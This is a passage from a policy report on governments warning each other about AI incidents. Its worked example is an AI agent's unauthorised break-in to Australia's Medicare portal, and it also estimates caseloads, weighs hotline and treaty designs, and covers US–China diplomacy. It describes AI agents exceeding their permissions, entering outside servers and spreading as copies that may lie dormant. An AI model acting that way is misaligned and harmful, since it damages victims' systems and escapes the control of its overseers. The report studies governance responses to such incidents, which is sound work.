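- what the agent read, changed, copied or left behind
- addresses, account names and file names that others can search for
- the likely cause, and the causes the sender hasn't ruled out
- whether other copies, models or developers may have the same problem
- relevant test results, with the conditions of the test
- who can stop the system, and whether anyone has confirmed that it stopped
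- help needed, and the time of the next update

Some information would help an attacker and must stay out of both messages:

- steps or code for exploiting a flaw that nobody has fixed
- prompts that led the model to attack
- full transcripts of a successful break-in
- working passwords and login tokens
- any technical detail of a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon

The victim and the maker of the faulty software need details of the flaw, and the victim may also need the transcript. The developer should send these separately, encrypted and addressed to named people. Other countries would get only the product's name and the signs of an attack. For a weapons case, the warning might contain little more than the kind of weapon and a request for a secure call.

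### How may recipients use a warning, and what happens next?

If countries punish those who report incidents honestly, they will receive fewer reports in future. In November 2021 South Africa quickly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many governments had banned flights from the region. A government that responded to every AI warning by blocking the developer's products would discourage other developers from reporting incidents.

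A compromise borrowed from aviation and cyber law would let recipients use a warning to protect systems, investigate and alert people at risk, but not as evidence of fault. Letting recipients use a warning however they like would be simpler but would discourage senders from being candid, and giving senders full immunity would be unfair to victims. Each message could carry a label showing who may see it. No rule would reliably stop an intelligence service from reading a warning, which is another reason to leave out dangerous details.

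The recipient would acknowledge the first message within an hour, tell the affected organisation and make sure it saved its logs. The developer would search its own records for similar behaviour, and other developers would check theirs if the update suggested a shared cause. A 14-day limit for these searches seems reasonable, because Anthropic found its three incidents within a day of starting to look.

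Ortega would also let the government agency inspect the model and the developer's documents to find the root cause, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. US nuclear regulators have this kind of authority. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, they began research that led to new fire safety rules for plants in 1980. Foreign governments wouldn't have such powers over an American developer, but they could ask to see the findings.

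Before the sender closes a case, the affected country should agree that the agent has stopped, that the victims know what happened, and that somebody has dealt with the flaw. For an agent that has spread, Gruetzemacher separates containment from removing the threat. If people lift containment before the threat is gone, a dormant copy on a forgotten machine could restart the incident. If weights are stolen, nobody can get every copy back. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from the cleanup of polluted land, where regulators sometimes accept a level of remaining contamination that suits the land's future use. Governments could likewise close a stolen-weights case with a written statement of the remaining danger and a date for reviewing it.

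### The Medicare case replayed

On 18 June neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew about the breach, so no trigger could have prompted a notification that day. The first opportunity would have come on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems. An enquiry naming the server that Hugging Face's investigators had found might have reached OpenAI that week, a few days before OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July.

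A 14-day search of OpenAI's records would then have ended between about 31 July and 3 August, about 8 to 11 days before OpenAI found the Medicare breach. This assumes that a faster search would have found the breach. Even then, the portal's owner would have heard nothing for more than six weeks.

The difference is much larger when measured from the moment of discovery. The table uses the actual discovery date, 11 August, and an assumed time of 9 a.m. in San Francisco (2 a.m. on 12 August in Canberra).

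| Time after discovery | Under the design | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | OpenAI suspects that an agent entered an Australian government server, and the 24-hour deadline starts | OpenAI begins 30 days of checking |
| 6 hours | OpenAI sends the first message to the Australian and US points of contact; it is 8 a.m. in Canberra | No message |
| 7 hours | The Australian office acknowledges it, calls Services Australia and tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator | Services Australia's staff read the email after about 31 days; the coordinator hears after 39 |
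| 10 hours | Services Australia saves its logs and restricts access to the portal | No action |
| 24 hours | The US office decides that two incidents in two months form a pattern, and sends other countries a short alert with dates to search | No alert |
| 72 hours | OpenAI's update lists the files read and the test file created, and reports no sign of access to patient records | No update |
| About 4 days | Services Australia confirms the flaw, if it works as fast as it did in September | It confirms the flaw after 35 days |
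| 30 days | OpenAI's incident report is due on 10 September | OpenAI sends its first email on 10 September |

The flaw would have stayed open for about a month less. If Services Australia kept its logs for the typical 90 days, it would have had about five weeks to save the record of the break-in, instead of less than a week. But the central government would still have waited 54 days to hear about the breach, compared with the actual 93.

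The replay makes the design look better than it might in practice, because everyone in it does their job. OpenAI might have argued on 11 August that an odd log entry did not yet amount to reasonable suspicion. Regular exercises would help by showing which companies take that view.

### How many warnings would there be?

The Mitiga executive counted about 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, a pace of about 90 a year. If about half of these reached an outside party, as he estimates for incidents in general, that would be about 45 a year. Manifold separately counted 59 harmful incidents in 15 months, or about 47 a year. The two figures are close, although they measure different things.

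| Trigger | Assumption | Warnings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed severe harm abroad | No known incident of 2026 clearly qualifies | 0 or 1 |
| Agent reached an outsider in another country | A third of those that reached any outsider (invented) | 15 |
| Agent reached any outsider | Half of disclosed cases | 45 |
| Any unauthorised behaviour | All disclosed cases | 90 |
| The same, with full reporting | Companies now disclose one case in five | 450 |
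| The same, plus near misses | Ten near misses for each case (invented) | About 5,000 |

The one-in-five figure is the share of the Hive group's victims who had contacted law enforcement. It may not apply to AI developers, but it illustrates how many incidents could go unreported. With the trigger in the second row, the system would carry just over one message a month, which existing duty offices could easily manage. With the trigger in the last row, it would carry about 14 a day and need its own analysts.

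The starting figure may also be too high, because many of the disclosures came from developers searching old records after the attack on Hugging Face. If the 30 cases represent seven months of agent behaviour, from April to October, the annual total falls from 90 to about 51. But the number of agents is growing. If it doubled every year and their behaviour stayed the same, 15 warnings a year would become 120 after three years.

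Estimates based on the number of test runs are even less certain. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs reached a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 64,000 and one in 11,000, or 16 to 93 break-ins per million similar runs. But four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, so the uncertainty is larger. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, the rate of unsanctioned behaviour was about 1,900 times as high, because the test was harder and left the internet open. The caseload will therefore depend more on how developers test and supervise their agents than on how many runs they do.

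### A slower stream for near misses

People still disagree about whether incident systems should take precautions or only react to harm, according to The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance. Critics of including near misses can cite the last row of the table, where a few urgent warnings a month would be lost among thousands of reports. Supporters can argue that other developers might have learned from the events of 5 July at OpenAI.

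Separate reporting streams would satisfy both sides. Developers would report near misses each month to a body that can't punish them, much as American pilots report theirs to NASA. The body would remove company names where it could, look for common causes and publish short lessons. It could start with serious near misses, judged, as in aviation, by how many defences remained. Gomez and colleagues' eighth question could then help identify which of these deserve an alert to other countries.

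A near miss should move to the fast stream if the same danger may be active elsewhere. For example, if a network filter stops an agent from using a flaw in popular software, agents at other companies may be about to find the same flaw. The software's maker would need the details within a day, and other developers would need to know which product to protect.

The Future Society also thinks it is difficult to give companies effective incentives to disclose. A monthly schedule could help a little, because each report would draw less attention if a company filed one every month. If a large developer's reports were empty every month, that would be a reason to ask questions.

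### A hotline, a network or a treaty?

The same messages could travel through three different structures.

| | Bilateral channel | Network of national contacts | Treaty with a secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | US–Russian link for cyber incidents | Cyber response teams and the UN's directory | Nuclear convention and the IAEA |
| Who gets the warning | The other government | Whichever members the sender chooses | All members at risk |
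| Time to set up | Weeks or months | Months | Usually years |
| If a member stays silent | The other side can ask | Any member can ask | The secretariat can ask on behalf of all |
| Ability to see patterns | Only between two countries | Poor, unless someone collects the messages | Good, if members share enough |
| Main weakness | Leaves out everyone else | Nobody has to send anything | Slow to agree and to change |

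A bilateral channel is best for the most dangerous misunderstandings, because the two sides can speak frankly and agree on their own rules. The channel that the United States and China announced in September could serve this purpose, but it would not have helped Australia. Bilateral channels are also hard to extend to many countries, since connecting every pair among 100 countries would require 4,950 channels.

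A network needs only 100 contact offices and a shared list. Such a network could handle most of the replayed Medicare case, since the important steps were a telephone call and two messages. Its members could start with the contacts they already have for cyber incidents. But in a voluntary network, a government that wants to hide an incident can choose not to send a warning, and members with no AI expertise may not understand the warnings they receive.

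A treaty could turn these practices into duties. Its secretariat could combine reports from several developers, which Gomez and colleagues consider necessary for spotting shared causes, and run the near-miss stream. A loose network does both jobs badly. A secretariat may still lack the power to inspect anything, as the nuclear convention shows. It might also grow from a small office into a large one that expects to approve every message, which would delay urgent warnings.

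Countries can start without choosing a single structure. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, points out that organisations can use their own crisis protocols before states agree on a treaty. It suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Such an office could begin by keeping the list of contacts, checking that they answer, and organising exercises.

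Governments could draft a treaty in the meantime and leave arguments about enforcement for later. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's existing guidelines gave the drafters of the nuclear convention a head start.

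## Would rival governments agree to such a system and use it?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, so rivals can at least accept the idea. Neither has published rules for using it, and neither is publicly known to have sent a warning through it. Past crisis lines suggest that governments agree to set up a channel more readily than they answer it.

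### What Washington and Beijing have confirmed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned discussions about AI but not the proposed mechanism. On 24 September China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports nothing from the ministry about notification.

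The White House went further the next day, after Xi's visit to Washington. It announced that the two presidents had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it would cover both risks and benefits. A caption in a commentary from Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, describes the incident channel as agreed by both countries (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). However, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

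On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. China's public summary did not mention testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

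| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Confirmed | Confirmed, under a different name |
| Incident channel | Announced in September; still being set up in November | Chinese media report it as agreed |
| Exchange on testing before release | Bessent expects it | Not in the public summary |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent says the presidents agreed | Public accounts mention only human control of AI in general |
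| Who staffs the channel, what triggers a warning, what the recipient does | Not published | Not published |

The last row matters most in a crisis. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for sending and answering a warning, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### After the Shenzhen meeting

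Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The meeting seems to have produced no new details of the incident channel.

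The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

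Bessent's account of the conversation may be accurate, but an oral understanding that only one side has described gives officials little to rely on when deciding whether to send a warning. The incident channel has a firmer basis because the White House announced it in writing, but it still needs agreed operating rules.

The two countries set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. By early December neither government seemed to have published a result.

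UDN also reports that preparations were taking place within the trade talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, and he runs the AI dialogue with He Lifeng. This gives the dialogue senior support but also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Two weeks later, US agencies warned American companies of growing risks in China, and Beijing accused Washington of "smearing" it, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. China has previously broken off useful contacts over an unrelated dispute. In August 2022 it cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

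The incident channel would be safer if it were run by technical or security staff who keep working whatever happens to tariffs. The economic officials could keep running the dialogue.

### Positions at the UN

At the Security Council in September, the United States opposed a global regulatory body. Trump repeated the objection at APEC, where he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He has argued that slowing AI development would help China catch up. But Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. These positions are compatible if he means national rules and deals between the two leading AI powers. The best argument for this approach is that two governments can open a channel without waiting for 191 others to agree on its wording.

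China called for emergency mechanisms at the Council. In a July 2025 governance plan, it had already proposed sharing information about AI threats and developing emergency responses. It also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that month. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing objects to measures that could make it harder to catch up with American developers. China might therefore accept warnings more readily than capability thresholds that could stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

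Britain and France supported common rules. They host fewer frontier developers than the United States or China, so they would probably receive more warnings than they sent. Most other countries are in the same position, and Bengio's warning to the Council about threats that cross borders applies especially to them. A notification channel between only the United States and China would leave them out.

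Two wider declarations, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of 21 September and the Paris Call of 9 November, have no means of enforcement, so neither can make a reluctant government send a warning.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, including Americans and Chinese, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could help governments agree on what an incident showed, but it can't inspect a developer or operate an emergency line.

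Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The UN's next global dialogue on AI governance will be in New York in 2027. Naming a duty office or setting a date for a joint exercise at any of these points would be better evidence of progress than another statement about shared risks.

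### Would a government gain by telling?

A government that reports an incident immediately suffers embarrassment and exposes itself to possible legal claims. It may also reveal what its companies can do. For example, if the United States had warned China in July about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would have had to decide whether to mention that one of the models was an unreleased research model. The recipient could also use the warning to exploit the same software flaw or to justify banning the developer's products.

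Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government that reports an incident to the other side suffers 10 units of harm from embarrassment, 10 from revealing capabilities, 5 from legal claims and 5 from exploitation, for a total of 30. If it stays silent, it suffers no harm unless the other side finds out, in which case it suffers 60 units, because concealment adds to the damage. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected harm from silence is 60p, so reporting is less harmful when p is above 50%.

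The next table adds three changes, one after another.

| Situation | What silence saves before any discovery | Telling is better if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, with nothing in return | 30 | 50% |
| Telling also keeps the other side's warnings coming, worth 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Silence also brings a 2% chance of a dangerous misunderstanding that would cost 500 | 10 | 17% |
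| The warning is short, and recipients can't use it in court, which cuts the cost of telling by 10 | 0 | 0% |

The chance of discovery is probably low for many AI incidents, since Services Australia never noticed the agent in its Medicare portal. If so, the threat of exposure won't be enough to make governments warn each other. They would also need to make warnings easier to send and more useful to exchange.

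Rivals might have a stronger reason than friends to warn each other, because a rival is more likely to mistake an incident for an attack. Australia was unlikely to treat the Medicare breach as an American attack, but China might well suspect one if an American AI agent entered its power grid. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in The Straits Times' report on the alert system that the mechanism doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. However, revealing a capability to a rival is more damaging than revealing it to a friend.

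The value of warnings in return is less certain. A government that hides its own incidents will keep receiving warnings until the other side notices. The exchange could also become lopsided, since the best-documented incidents of 2026 came from American developers. The United States may not want to keep sending warnings if China never sends one, and it would have trouble telling whether a long silence from China reflected good behaviour, poor monitoring or concealment.

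OpenAI would bear much of the embarrassment and the legal claims from an incident, while the US government would gain most from avoiding a crisis with China. A developer left to decide for itself might therefore stay silent when its government would prefer to tell China, and the government can't pass on incidents that American developers haven't reported. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore questions whether the two countries would use the mechanism effectively, and The Straits Times adds that private companies are not part of it.

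Chinese developers face the additional obstacle that a technical warning to an American contact office could break China's rule against sharing unpublished software flaws abroad. They would probably have to send the warning through their government or leave out the flaw.

### Could a warning be a lie?

Critics also have good reason to distrust the channel because a state could attack a rival, wait until the rival noticed, and then send a message blaming a runaway AI agent. The more seriously governments took such warnings, the more useful this excuse would be.

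The recipient could check part of the story by asking the sender to stop the agent at an agreed minute and seeing whether the hostile traffic ended. This would show that the sender controlled the source, but not that the attack was an accident, since a state that had ordered the attack could stop it just as easily. The timing of the message would be better evidence, because a warning is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything than if it follows an accusation. This gives honest senders a further reason to be quick.

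The victim can benefit from a warning without believing the explanation in it, because it can block the addresses it lists and save its own logs while it investigates. Governments would have less reason to send false warnings under a rule that a warning never excuses the damage.

### Hotlines that worked, and ones nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union used their crisis channels even though their relations were at least as hostile as those between the United States and China today. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

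In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They didn't have to establish who was responsible before sending the warning. An AI agreement would need a similar rule.

India and Pakistan's record is mixed. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, including in 2026, less than a year after they fought each other. But on 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that came down about 120 km inside Pakistan, killing nobody. India had a military hotline to Pakistan but didn't use it to give a prompt warning, and it admitted the accident only two days later, after Pakistan made it public.

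This is perhaps the closest historical parallel to a runaway AI agent. A weapon crossed a border without orders from the government that owned it, and the other side could see the weapon but couldn't tell what was intended. The two countries avoided a crisis, more because of Pakistan's restraint than because of the channel.

China's record gives less reason for optimism. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States said was a mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, didn't take President Bill Clinton's call until a week after the bombing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

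Chinese leaders may have wanted time to agree on a position before talking. Chinese officials have also worried that crisis lines make American forces more willing to take risks near China. In both cases, China considered itself the wronged party and could show anger by refusing to talk. An AI warning would often put China in the same position, because the first message would come from the country whose agent caused the trouble.

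A warning can also get lost after it arrives. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews who saw the rocket. Officials brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike, though Russia recognised within minutes that the rocket wasn't a threat. Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal suggests that even a friendly government can have this problem.

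These cases suggest that routine exchanges survive hostility better than calls between leaders in the middle of a crisis, not that rivals cannot cooperate. The staff who ran the Washington–Moscow hotline tested it every hour. An AI channel could also carry regular test messages, and duty officers could have standing permission to send and acknowledge a first warning without asking a minister. Then, even if a minister refused a telephone call, as in 2023, the warning could still go through. Kelly and colleagues also think the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

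### Could rivals share and verify tests?

Test standards are in one respect harder to agree on than warnings, because governments can warn each other without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, but they can't rely on a foreign test result unless they trust the tester. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, EconoTimes reports.

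| What one side could share | Secrets at risk | Whether the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, scoring rules and reporting conditions | Almost none | Yes, by reading them |
| Harmless tasks and the harness | Few | Yes, by running them |
| Results for a model anyone can download | Few | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Results for a released model whose weights are private | Some | Partly, through ordinary customer access |
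| Results for an unreleased model | Many | Only with the developer's cooperation |
| Real questions about weapons, or working attacks | Too many to share | No |

Nuclear testing offers a precedent for the middle of this table. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments disagreed about how to verify a treaty limiting the size of nuclear explosions, so they used these tests to compare ways of estimating it. Each let the other's scientists onto a secret test site without revealing the design of its weapons. The two governments agreed on verification rules in 1990.

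Joint AI tests on harmless tasks could begin with one Chinese and one American model that anyone can download. They could reduce each side's suspicion that the other was designing tests to embarrass it. In 2025 NIST's AI centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Chinese officials could reasonably have seen that as advertising, even if the measurements were sound.

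For private models, a developer could record a cryptographic hash of the weights when it ran the test. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. An inspector later given access to the weights could check that they were the ones the developer had tested, without taking a copy. The hash wouldn't show that customers were using the same model, or that the developer had made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities during the test.

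Inspectors could check a developer's results by repeating only a random sample of the test. If the developer had falsified a tenth of its results, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one false result. Inspectors would have to run each task several times, because an honest result can also change by chance from one run to the next.

Inspectors would still need access to the models, and rival governments probably won't grant it for now. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. While that dispute lasts, the US is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors test a private American model, even in a sealed room. A third country that both sides trusted might be able to host the test, but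 its staff would become obvious targets for spies.

Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They could make progress on this without inspections if each government enforced its own rules and published its testing method. Neither would have proof that the other had enforced its rules, but each could run the other's published tests on any model the other's companies released for download. These checks would reveal more about China's models than America's, because China's leading developers publish their weights more often. Beijing might therefore ask for something in return, such as access to test American models that Chinese users can't normally reach.
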